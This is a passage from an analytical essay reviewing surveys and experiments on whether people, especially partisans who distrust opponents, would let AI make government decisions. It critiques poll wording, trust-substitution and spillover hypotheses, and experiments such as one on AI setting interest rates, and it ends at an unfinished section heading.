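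Two more questions followed the same pattern. After a remark about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, 36% supported letting an AI system determine people's rights. After a remark about wars such as the one in Ukraine, 35% supported giving an AI system control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths. Letting AI control those militaries is a much more drastic proposal than letting it run domestic policy, but support was only six points lower. Many supporters were probably expressing frustration or approving of the stated benefit, without thinking much about the specific authority they would be handing over.

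The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and the toplines also name the website StoppingSocialism.com. Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, called the results "stunning" and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. A large number supports that warning, so Heartland's opposition to AI government doesn't rule out an inflated figure. Kendal attributed the result to disillusionment with institutions, but the questions reminded respondents of that disillusionment before they said what they wanted.

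The 41% figure is still informative. About half of the young voters said no despite the one-sided introduction, which suggests that a clear majority would say no to a neutral question. A fifth were strongly in favor, and a couple of introductory sentences probably didn't persuade all of them. The total can't show whether hostility to the other party affected voters' answers.

Wording has caused similar problems in European surveys. World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. Two years later, IE University in Spain published much higher figures, from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, points out that the later question combined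 two proposals, reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Anyone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to agree. The rise from a quarter to about half is therefore poor evidence that Europeans changed their minds.

### Do 58% of people trust chatbots more than politicians?

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index draws on Global Dialogues, the nonprofit's regular surveys of people around the world about AI. This is the most widely repeated figure, and it appears on news sites such as CleanTechnica (2026). Other accounts of the same surveys give figures of 50%, 38% and 28%, mostly because they report the answers to different questions.

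Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* most clearly separates trust in chatbots from the belief that AI could make better decisions than government representatives. In the fourth round of the survey, 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In the same round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

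The lower figure for trust in chatbots, 50%, comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds from March to August 2025. In the same organization's *Democracy and AI* (2025), 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This figure is separate from the 28% about officials.

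| What respondents said | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | 58% | Round 4, 2025 |
| They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | 50% | Three rounds combined, 2025 |
| They trust elected officials to act in their best interests | 28% | Round 4, 2025 |
| AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | 38% | Round 4, 2025 |
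| AI should override rules or authorities for a better outcome | 28% | 2025 |
| AI should make community decisions on their behalf | 3.7% | Round 9, 2026 |

*Democracy and AI* also reports that 58% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives. This figure probably comes from the question about trust, since the project's other accounts put that share between 37% and 38%.

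The headline claim that 58% of people trust chatbots more than officials doesn't follow from the round 4 figures. The share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. The project would need to compare each person's two answers to find out how many trust one more than the other.

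Even a correct comparison of trust in chatbots and officials would be weak evidence about delegation. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges". A chatbot tries to help the person using it, while an official has to choose between people who want different things. My chatbot might write a good appeal against my audit, but that doesn't give my neighbor a reason to let it decide which of us gets audited. People also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, by 56.6% to 34.6% according to Agnew, the project's research director. A government that handed decisions to AI would probably buy it from one of those companies, and voters would know where it came from.

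The Index describes its respondents as "a representative sample of the globe", but the Collective Intelligence Project says its ninth round, in 2026, is not a nationally representative poll. For that round, it recruited 1,103 participants in 69 countries through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies. All needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. Such people probably use AI more than other people in their countries do, so the results may exaggerate the world's enthusiasm for AI.

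In the ninth round, 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7% wanted AI to make them. Another 49.7% wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. So at most about one in ten of the people who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives wanted it to decide.

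Some of this gap exists because the second question included the option of keeping the decision. But many people also object to AI having authority, however well it performs. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should decide because they live with the results.

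Quinnipiac University (2026) found something similar in medical imaging, where accuracy is easier to measure. It asked Americans how they would want scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Most people wanted to use AI without giving it the final word. While 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted a human alone and only 3% wanted AI alone.

### Support falls as authority rises

König's survey of 1,115 German adults found that support for using AI in politics and public administration fell as the AI's authority rose. Respondents rated six uses on a five-point scale: routine administrative tasks, complex administrative tasks, informing political decisions (for example in ministries), assisting members of parliament, making decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint. Support for replacing politicians was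 very low on average, though about 10% of respondents gave it a score of three or higher.

The reasons for support also changed with the role AI would have. People who were optimistic about AI in general were much more likely to accept it in administration or as an aid to politicians. When AI would replace politicians, optimism mattered less than half as much, and people's ideas about democracy mattered more. People who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were more opposed, while those who thought politicians should be left to get on with governing were more supportive. People who wanted experts to govern were no more supportive of AI than anyone else, and general discontent with politics explained little.

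Everyday use of AI may do little to make people willing to let it govern. Rutgers found that 68% of Americans used AI for personal purposes in 2026, up from 45% in late 2024. Yet between 45% and 54% said AI should have no role in certain high-stakes decisions.

Researchers can also measure acceptance by asking how much weight AI should have when it shares a decision with people. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies that did this with UK respondents. Respondents were willing to give AI a minority share, considerably smaller than that of politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI advising these humans to AI deciding by itself. Similarly, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that survey respondents in the UK and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool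 but strongly opposed to handing decisions over to it.

Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people accepted AI more readily when a decision was less ideologically charged. This complicates the idea that polarization encourages delegation. People have the most reason to fear an opponent's decision on abortion or immigration, but they are also likely to be most reluctant to let AI decide those issues. The fear may outweigh the reluctance for technical decisions with partisan consequences, such as setting interest rates or choosing which tax returns to audit.

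### How both 41% and 80% can be right

The strongest apparent contradiction to the Rasmussen poll is a 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that they rated this "extremely" or "very" important, and that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. The parties differed more over the pace of development, which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought was too fast.

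If both results applied to the same voters, 41% would want AI to control most public policy and 80% would want humans to control AI, so at least 21% would hold both views. The actual overlap is uncertain because the surveys took place almost a year apart and Rasmussen polled only likely voters under 40. Youth alone doesn't explain the difference, though, since people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people over 60.

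People can hold both views without contradicting themselves. An AI system that chooses which tax returns to audit, and lets people appeal to a human, makes many decisions but remains under human control by most people's standards. Rasmussen's proposal goes much further, but the question didn't say whether Congress could cancel the arrangement, and some supporters may have assumed it could. Others may have understood "human control" to mean preventing AI from attacking people. One person quoted in the Fortune story, for example, mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

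The AP-NORC question is also easy to agree with, because people rated human control without having to give up anything for it. They might have answered differently if keeping a human in charge meant slower decisions or relying on someone they distrusted. Rasmussen's wording encouraged people to accept AI and AP-NORC's encouraged them to want it controlled, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people would vote to transfer a particular decision to AI.

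The studies also differ in the human alternative they offer. Chugunova and Luhan offered an anonymous stranger, and most people chose the algorithm. Rasmussen offered "most human lawmakers", a group that respondents had just heard criticized, and 41% chose AI. Quinnipiac offered a human's reading alongside the AI's, and almost nobody wanted AI alone. In the ninth Global Dialogue, people could choose to decide for themselves, and almost nobody wanted AI to decide. The tasks also differed, so these results can't isolate the effect of the alternative, but respondents seem most willing to choose AI when the alternative is people they don't know or don't like.

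The tax-audit voter can't pick the returns personally and can only choose who does. The closest comparison in the ninth Global Dialogue comes from respondents who wanted someone else to make community decisions. Of all respondents, 8.4% preferred a human to decide and 3.7% preferred AI. About three in ten of this group therefore chose AI, but that is only about 40 people out of 130, too few to support a firm conclusion. Respondents also weren't told who the human would be, and some of the 90 who chose a human might have chosen AI if that human had belonged to the other party.

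## Does distrust of people turn into trust in AI?

A voter who distrusts an official may want a machine to decide instead, but may also distrust any machine the official chooses. Which response is stronger matters for link 2. Both require link 1, distrust of the people in office.

### Trust follows the White House

Pollsters have asked Americans since 1958 how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, reports that 73% answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in 1958, compared with 17% in September 2025. Since the 1970s, trust has consistently been higher among supporters of the president's party. The latest change of president shows how quickly the parties trade places:

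| Trust Washington always or most of the time | May 2024 (Biden) | September 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 9% |
| Republicans | 11% | 26% |
| All adults | 22% | 17% |

These figures count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The national figure fell by only five points because the parties moved in opposite directions. The size of the swing varies between surveys. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) reports that Democratic trust fell only from 39% to 31%.

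Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) shows a much wider gap on a question about the executive branch, which the president runs. In September 2025, 92% of Republicans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in it, compared with 4% of Democrats. The Republican figure rose 83 points in a year. Independents' trust barely changed, and in both years it was closer to that of the party out of power.

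In the same month, 92% of Republicans trusted the executive branch at least a fair amount, but only 26% trusted Washington to do right most of the time. "A fair amount" is an easier standard to meet, and "Washington" includes Congress and career officials. Even so, most people whose party holds the presidency still distrust the government somewhat, and that distrust wouldn't disappear when their side wins.

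Gallup's longer series fits link 1 well. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, average trust across five measures of the federal government fell by 35 points among opponents of the president's party, 26 points among independents, and six points among the president's own supporters. Dislike of the other party rose over the same period, but so did many other things that could have lowered trust.

The tax-audit office is a state agency, and 59% of Americans trust their state government. Nationally, Democrats and Republicans differ by only six points, but opposite gaps in Republican-led and Democratic-led states largely cancel out in that average. Gallup expects that Democrats in Texas trust their state government much less than Republicans there do, though its samples are too small to check this.

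### Does polarization cause the distrust?

In Kelly's comparison of 42 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in affective polarization was associated with a fall in trust of 0.12 to 0.24 standard deviations, depending on which other factors the analysis accounted for.

The gap in trust between election winners and losers didn't widen with polarization in these data, perhaps because Kelly counted people as winners if their party held even one cabinet seat. Many of the countries have coalition governments, so a voter can count as a winner while opponents run most ministries. Kelly cites American research by Hetherington and Rudolph in which the trust gap between the parties grew with affective polarization.

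Kelly ran the experiment in the United Kingdom in March 2025, with 2,257 people. Each person read one of five short texts written like newspaper articles. Three described the public as less polarized than people commonly think, in its feelings toward opponents, in its policy views or in both. The other two were controls and didn't mention polarization. Everyone then rated their trust in politicians, parties and parliament.

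The article about both kinds of polarization raised trust by 0.14 standard deviations. The article about feelings alone raised it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. That effect rose to 0.15 and became significant when Kelly dropped people who had misread the article's tone. However, dropping people based on how they responded to a treatment can bias the comparison. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs about polarization affect trust, and weaker evidence that hostility in particular matters. It made people less worried about polarization, so applying its results to rising polarization assumes that the effect works in reverse.

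### Substitution or spillover

Trust substitution is the hypothesis that distrust of people or institutions raises trust in AI. If the hypothesis is right, people with little trust in the current human decision-makers should view AI more favorably than people with more trust in them. After an election, support for AI should also rise among voters whose side lost.

Trust spillover is the rival hypothesis that distrust of institutions extends to the AI they use. It predicts that people who distrust the government will also doubt its AI, and that voters who backed the losing side in an election will become less confident in that AI afterward.

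Each could be true of different people, or of the same person in different situations. If a survey shows no relationship between trust in government and support for AI, the two effects may be canceling each other out.

### The case for substitution

The most direct evidence for substitution comes from content moderation, which means finding and removing harmful posts on social media. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2024) studied the mental shortcuts people use to judge an automated moderator. The "positive machine heuristic" is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the "negative machine heuristic" is the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments.

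Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which 676 Americans believed they were helping to test a new moderation system. Each read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw a post that the system had or had not flagged. The researchers told them that the decision came from AI, a human or both, and afterwards asked about their politics, experience with technology and tendency to distrust others.

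People who distrusted others put more trust in the AI's decisions, apparently because they thought of machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Believing that machines are free from ideological bias is very close to perceiving them as neutral, so perceived neutrality might come from distrust of other people. Experienced users of technology tended to trust the AI less, because they doubted that machines could detect the nuances of language. If familiarity has this effect more widely, the machine heuristic could weaken as people use AI more.

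Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which Molina and Sundar think may come from distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies. This is the study's closest evidence on partisan distrust. It would be an odd case of trust in AI replacing trust in people, since social media companies usually run the AI moderators. The researchers also didn't change anyone's level of distrust, so some other trait could explain why distrustful people trusted the AI more.

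Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose a similar mechanism called "deferred trust", in which people who distrust human advisers rely on AI because it seems more neutral or competent. They asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance in each of 30 situations, which ranged from finding out what year the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on somebody.

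Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They mostly used AI for factual questions and preferred people for social and moral ones. The researchers analyzed three situations in detail, and students favored AI in all three. In those situations, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

The pattern was weak. The study's statistical models used trust, age, technology use and other traits to predict which students would choose AI. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, the models ranked the pair correctly 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper emphasizes average precision, on which the models scored at least 0.86, but even guessing scores high on that measure when most people choose AI, as they did in these situations. None of the situations was political, and asking a chatbot about light bulbs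 is very different from giving it authority over other people.

### What country averages can hide

Substitution also appears in a comparison of countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combined World Values Survey data on trust in other people with data on trust in AI from a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across 38 countries, people tended to trust AI more where they trusted each other less (r = −0.346, p = 0.033). The paper concludes that AI can compensate for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

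Squaring the correlation gives 0.12, so differences in interpersonal trust account for about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI. With only 38 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.03 to −0.60.

A more serious problem is that the hypothesis is about individuals and the data are about countries. Inferring one from the other is called the ecological fallacy. Two invented countries show how it can go wrong:

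| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust other people | 60% | 20% |
| Trust in AI among people who trust others | 40% | 70% |
| Trust in AI among people who don't | 30% | 60% |
| Trust in AI overall | 36% | 62% |

Country B has less trust in people and more trust in AI, which fits the correlation. Yet in both countries, people who trust others are ten points more likely to trust AI. Something else must raise trust in AI across Country B, perhaps a younger population or a fast-growing economy. A researcher who saw only the first and last rows could easily conclude, wrongly, that distrust of people makes them trust AI.

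In a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). But people in high-trust countries were not consistently more optimistic than people in low-trust countries. For example, in Norway and Iceland, where trust in institutions is usually high, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the suggested benefits of government AI. The same was true in Latvia and Slovakia, where trust is usually low.

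The OECD result is compatible with the 38-country correlation because they concern different kinds of trust and AI. But anyone using OECD country averages to study individuals would have missed the relationship.

### The case for spillover

The OECD's 2025 survey asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. On average across countries, 43% were confident about better-tailored services and 42% about lower costs. Fewer were confident about fair and unbiased treatment (35%) or the protection of personal information (32%). About a third (35%) weren't confident about any of the six.

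The low figure for fairness is a problem for the idea that voters who distrust officials will prefer AI. They would prefer a machine only if it seemed fairer than the official, and most people don't expect their government's AI to be fair. People who feel they may face discrimination were more skeptical than average, even though they might have more reason than others to want an impartial machine. Among them, 40% had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. By contrast, Black respondents in the red-light camera experiment favored automation when reminded of who served in the local police.

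People who trusted the national government were more optimistic about government AI, as were people who trusted the civil service, even after the OECD accounted for age, education, knowledge of AI and country. Among the governance factors, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies properly was most strongly associated with this optimism. People who had this confidence expected agencies to achieve, on average, 0.75 more of the six outcomes than similar people who didn't.

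Part of this relationship comes from the question's wording. Respondents rated whether "government agencies" would use AI well, so someone who thinks agencies do everything badly had to give a low rating whatever they thought of AI. The result is good evidence that people judge the government's AI by their opinion of the government, but it is little evidence of how they would judge an AI that took decisions away from the government.

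Age is an exception, because older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do but are much more skeptical of its AI. Among people aged 50 and over, 41% had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of people under 30. Attitudes to the technology can evidently outweigh trust in the institution that uses it.

Spillover may be common outside government too. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications and noted that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. Trust in a diagnostic system, for instance, may come partly from trust in the health service. However, only about one in eight of the publications used a survey experiment, so most of this literature can show that the two kinds of trust are correlated but not that one causes the other.

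### AI that helps officials and AI that replaces them

The two hypotheses might both be right if people were judging different arrangements. Distrust of a government could lower people's trust in an AI system that the government runs, but raise their trust in one that replaces the government. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in the UK and Japan, asking each person about both kinds of AI.

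*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyzes support for AI that helps members of parliament (MPs) make better decisions and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analyzes support for using AI in simple and complex administrative tasks. Each analysis excludes incomplete answers and covers almost 1,000 people in the UK and more than 2,000 in Japan.

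The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 5. It also shows how much support rose with each extra point of trust in government, measured on a seven-point scale, among people of similar age, sex, education, ideology, trust in others and willingness to take risks.

| What AI would do | UK support | UK rise per point of trust | Japan support | Japan rise per point of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
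| Simple administrative tasks | 2.72 | 0.13 | 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 0.10 | 2.75 | 0.09 |
| Help MPs decide | 2.12 | 0.10 | 2.48 | 0.08 |
| Decide instead of politicians | 1.40 | 0.02 (not significant) | 2.21 | 0.05 |

The results in both the UK and Japan fit trust in government spilling over to AI when officials or MPs would be using it. In the UK, people with the most trust in government rated AI help for MPs about 0.6 points higher than similar people with the least trust. When AI would replace politicians, the relationship nearly disappears in the UK and weakens in Japan.

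That is roughly half of what the reconciliation requires. If distrust made people want a machine in place of the government, both numbers in the bottom row would be negative, but neither is. Substitution may still partly offset spillover in that row. Another possible explanation for the UK result is that nearly four in five people there chose the lowest possible answer, which leaves very little room for answers to vary with trust.

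The relationships also shrink when the analysis accounts for people's attitudes to AI, such as whether they find it scary or beneficial. In the UK, trust in government then no longer significantly predicts support for AI in complex administrative tasks. People may think AI is beneficial partly because they trust those who will use it, in which case accounting for that belief hides some of the spillover. Alternatively, some people may be more positive than others about both governments and technology.

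Replacing politicians with AI also doesn't remove government entirely, since somebody has to choose the system, pay for it and set its goals. In the tax-audit case, this would normally be the governor's own office. A Democrat who distrusts a Republican governor would have to trust that office to set up a system that limits the office's own power. An AI controlled by a court or a bipartisan board might avoid the problem, but the survey question didn't specify who would be in charge.

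### Distrust of whom?

The studies also measure distrust of different people. Separating distrust of people in general, of institutions and of the other party gives a more detailed set of predictions:

| Whom the person distrusts | AI that the government controls | AI outside the government's control |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | Somewhat attractive | Attractive |
| Government institutions | Unattractive | Attractive if someone trusted runs it |
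| The other party | Unattractive while that party governs | Attractive while that party governs |

**People in general.** Molina and Sundar's results and the Colombian study fit the top row, but the surveys in the UK and Japan don't. In both countries, people who trusted others were, if anything, slightly more supportive of government AI. In the UK, trust in others had no relationship with support for AI that would replace politicians. The results may differ because people picture the human alternatives to AI differently. A distrustful person can easily imagine a content moderator as a biased stranger, but may think of public administration as rules and offices.

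This general distrust has grown in the United States. According to Gallup, trust in the American people's judgment on political issues is about 30 points lower this decade than in the 1970s. It fell by similar amounts among Democrats, Republicans and independents. If distrust does push people toward machines, support for AI could grow in both parties at once, without the flipping that the tax-audit model predicts.

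**Institutions.** The left-hand column of this row has the strongest evidence of all, because the OECD and both of Pickering and colleagues' analyses agree. The right-hand column has little support. König's German survey also found that general discontent with politics did little to explain support for replacing politicians with AI.

None of these surveys directly measured distrust of the other party, but Pickering and colleagues recorded people's position on a left–right scale. The center-left Labour Party governed the UK at the time, so people on the right were mostly in opposition. Support for letting AI decide instead of politicians was about 0.4 points higher at the right end of the scale than at the left end. In Japan, where a conservative party led the government, support was higher on the left, but the difference was not statistically significant.

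Partisan substitution is one of several possible explanations for this pattern. Right-leaning Britons were also more supportive of AI that helps MPs, by about as much, although they had little reason to want better decisions from a parliament with a Labour majority. Pickering and colleagues suggest that conservative Britons may associate AI with economic growth. A single survey can't show whether their support comes from being on the right or from being out of power.

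Surveying the same people before and after a change of government would separate spillover from substitution. When Democrats' trust in Washington fell from 35% to 9%, their confidence in federal AI systems should also have fallen if distrust spills over, while their support for AI beyond the president's control should have risen if people substitute AI for officials they distrust. Both could have happened at once, and a question about "AI in government" would not have distinguished them. The Global Dialogues figures on chatbots and elected officials have the same weakness because they don't specify the officials' party. Experiments such as *Ad Machina* are more informative because they name the human's party.

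### Other outlets for distrust

Even people who badly want to take power away from ordinary politicians don't have to give it to a machine. *Political distrust and preferences for regime type* (Kelly, 2025) tested whether distrust makes authoritarian rule more attractive.

Part of the evidence comes from British and American panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly over several years. The British panel had 59,366 members and asked about "a strong leader who doesn't bother with parliament or elections". The American panel had 2,839 and asked about a milder proposal, a leader who "bends the rules to get things done". In both countries, people became more supportive of a strong leader as their own political trust fell. Fixed traits such as upbringing can't explain this change, because each person is compared with their own earlier answers.

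The changes were small. A one-point fall in trust on a seven-point scale went with a rise in support of 0.03 points in Britain and 0.075 points in the United States, on a five-point scale. Kelly's separate analysis of 83 countries suggests that the effects build up over time. Kelly estimates that a permanent fall of one standard deviation in a country's political trust eventually lowers support for democracy by about 11 points out of 100.

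Kelly also ran an experiment with about 4,800 Americans. Reading that politicians are trustworthy raised political trust by 0.38 points on an 11-point scale and lowered support for authoritarian rule by 0.16. A passage meant to increase distrust failed to do so, perhaps because trust was already low. The experiment shows that raising trust can reduce support for authoritarian rule, but the claim that losing trust increases support depends on the panels and the country data.

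Distrustful people may also turn to referendums or to rule by experts. Reviewing earlier research, Kelly describes the evidence for both as mixed, and cites a 2025 study by Van der Meer and Janssen that found no system of government that distrustful people consistently prefer. Distrustful people could choose any of these options over AI, which Kelly didn't ask about.

A strong leader from their own side can give committed partisans the policies they want, while a neutral AI would give them only a compromise. Partisans who think their side can take power and keep it should therefore prefer the strong leader.

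## Do people prefer AI when a political opponent is in charge?

Partisans whose opponents hold office can't install a strong leader of their own, at least until the next election, so giving their opponents' decisions to a machine may look like the best option left. The tax-audit model predicts this preference and link 2 requires it, but most surveys about AI in government don't mention whose side the human decision-maker is on. One experiment does, and several others come close by describing a human whom some respondents have a reason to distrust.

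### One Fed chair, two presidents

In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe and colleagues asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the base interest rate, which the Federal Reserve sets. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some respondents that Powell was Trump's choice and others that he was Biden's.

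This makes *Ad Machina* an unusually clean test. Powell's record and the AI are the same whichever text a respondent reads, so neither Powell's skill nor the AI's can explain a difference in the answers. In an earlier conference version, DiGiuseppe and colleagues expected that hearing Biden had appointed Powell would lower support for AI among Democrats and raise it among Republicans, and that hearing Trump had appointed him would have the opposite effects.

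As predicted, people supported AI more when the text named a president from the other party than when it named one from their own.

This comparison can't show which group's support changed. Suppose 30% of people would support AI if they knew nothing about the appointment. If support is 36% among those who read about an opponent and 30% among those who read about a co-partisan, distrust of the opponent has increased support for AI. If the figures are 30% and 24%, the gap is still six points, but it comes entirely from people who are content to leave the job with their own side, so partisanship would slow delegation. A group that read nothing about the appointment would distinguish the two cases, but the reported effect compares only the two groups that read about a partisan appointee.

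The Fed may also provoke relatively little partisan distrust. Its chair is supposed to be independent of the president, so many people who learn that Biden reappointed Powell won't conclude that Powell takes orders from Democrats. An auditor who works for a Republican governor might provoke a stronger reaction. But people are relatively willing to give AI technical jobs like setting interest rates, so the experiment is weak evidence about decisions on abortion or immigration.

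### What "over 45%" means

The main result in *Ad Machina* is a complier average causal effect, the effect of a text on the people whose beliefs it changed. Researchers use it because many respondents ignore what they read or already have a firm opinion, and including them understates the effect of a change in belief.

For example, a hypothetical experiment could randomly split 1,000 partisans into two groups of 500. One group reads that a president from the opposing party appointed the Fed chair, and the other reads that a president from their own party did.

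1. **Beliefs.** Afterwards, 350 people in the first group think the chair is an out-partisan, and so do 150 people in the second. Since the groups were alike to begin with, the text made the difference for about 200 people out of 500, or 40%. These are the compliers.
2. **Support for AI.** In the first group, 170 people support letting AI set interest rates, compared with 140 in the second. That is 34% against 28%, so the plain effect of the text is six percentage points.
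3. **The complier effect.** If the text could change someone's view of AI only by changing their view of the chair, all 30 extra supporters must be among the 200 compliers. The effect on compliers is therefore 30 out of 200, or 15 points.

The third step is valid only if its condition holds. Suppose that ten of the 30 extra supporters had always thought of the chair as an opponent, and became supporters because the text reminded them how much they dislike the president. The effect on compliers would then be 20 out of 200, or ten points, and the standard calculation would overstate it by half. A text about Trump or Biden in an election summer could easily affect people this way.

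Compliers also know so little about the Fed that reading one text can change which side they think its chair is on, and their views on who should set interest rates may be just as easy to change.

The abstract of *Ad Machina* reports a complier effect of "over 45%" without giving a unit. The figure could mean 45% of a standard deviation, 45% more supporters than before, or a rise of 45 percentage points. The table shows how support among compliers would change under each interpretation, from two invented starting points. The first row assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve.

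| Meaning of "45%" | Support starts at 30% | Support starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of a standard deviation | 47% | 20% |
| 45% more supporters | 43.5% | 14.5% |
| 45 percentage points | 75% | 55% |

The first meaning is the most likely. In the conference version, DiGiuseppe and colleagues reported a rise of 35% of a standard deviation when the text led people to see the chair as an opponent. DiGiuseppe's companion study of support for the Fed's independence uses the same unit. A rise of 45 percentage points would be extraordinary for a short text about an appointment. Reading the abstract to mean that nearly half of partisans switch to AI is probably a large mistake, but confusing the first two meanings matters much less, at least when support starts near 30%.

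The plain effect is harder to determine. If it were the 35% in the conference version, the text must have changed the beliefs of about 78% of respondents (0.35 divided by 0.45), which seems high for a fact about a central banker. The 35% may instead be an earlier estimate of the complier effect, in which case the plain effect is smaller than both 35% and 45%. If the text changed the beliefs of 40% of people, as in the example, the plain effect would then be 14% to 18% of a standard deviation.

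### What this would do to a whole electorate

A large effect on some partisans can be a small effect on the public as a whole. The numbers in this example are all hypothetical. In an electorate, 40% of people support the governing party, 40% support the opposition and 20% are independents. At first, 30% of each group want AI to make a particular decision. Opposition supporters then come to see the official who makes that decision as an opponent, and support for AI among those who do rises to 47%, which corresponds to an effect of 45% of a standard deviation.

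| What happens | Governing party | Independents | Opposition | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks about the official's party | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All opposition supporters see an opponent | 30% | 30% | 47% | 37% |
| Half of opposition supporters see an opponent | 30% | 30% | 38.5% | 33% |
| All see an opponent, and the governing party's supporters cool on AI | 20% | 30% | 47% | 33% |

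Support for AI rises by seven points at most, so it would have to start at about 43% to reach a majority. If it starts at 10%, which is closer to what surveys find when AI would decide alone, it rises to about 14%.

A change of government doesn't raise overall support either. When the opposition wins, support among its voters returns to 30%, and support among the other side's voters rises to 47%. Overall support stays at 37%, but different people provide the extra seven points. The effect could still matter if the public were already closely divided, or if legislators paid most attention to the voters who had changed their minds.

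### When the official belongs to another group

Race is a useful comparison with party because some Americans have good reason to expect worse treatment from officials of another race. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this would lead people to prefer an algorithm. In October 2020 they asked 970 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to imagine that they had applied for welfare. Each person saw three pairs of possible reviewers for their application and picked one from each pair. The reviewers were either government agents or algorithms, with different amounts of training, and the human reviewers also differed in race and sex.

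This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features at random and estimate how much each one changes people's choices. Human reviewers were 10.3 percentage points more likely to be chosen than algorithms. Training mattered much more. Reviewers with five or six years of it were 29.8 points more likely to be chosen than those with less than one year.

Black respondents preferred Black reviewers to other humans by more than ten points. They also clearly preferred a Black reviewer to the algorithm, but had no clear preference between the algorithm and a reviewer of another race, although Gaozhao and colleagues had expected them to prefer the algorithm in that case. Women, whom the researchers had expected to behave similarly, treated male and female reviewers much the same when the alternative was an algorithm.

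The evidence for indifference is limited. Only about 800 of the 5,820 profiles were algorithms, and Black respondents saw only some of those, so the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction. But a study of medical care by Lee and Rich (2021), cited by Gur and colleagues, found a similar pattern. People who trusted the medical system trusted a human doctor more than AI, while people who distrusted it had no such preference. In both studies, distrust seems to have removed the usual preference for humans without creating a preference for machines.

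If distrust of political opponents works the same way, a Democrat facing a Republican auditor would become indifferent between the auditor and AI, and something else, such as lower cost, would have to make them prefer AI. Black respondents reacted more strongly in the American experiment on red-light cameras, but being stopped by the police is more frightening than having someone check a form. Gaozhao and colleagues deliberately chose a dull, low-stakes task. A tax audit probably falls somewhere between that and a police stop.

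The respondents also didn't see the algorithm as especially impartial, though perceived neutrality is supposed to be its main advantage over a biased official. They thought it was no more likely than a government agent to apply the rules consistently, and less likely to apply "equity" when reviewing applications.

### Does thinking about AI make officials look worse?

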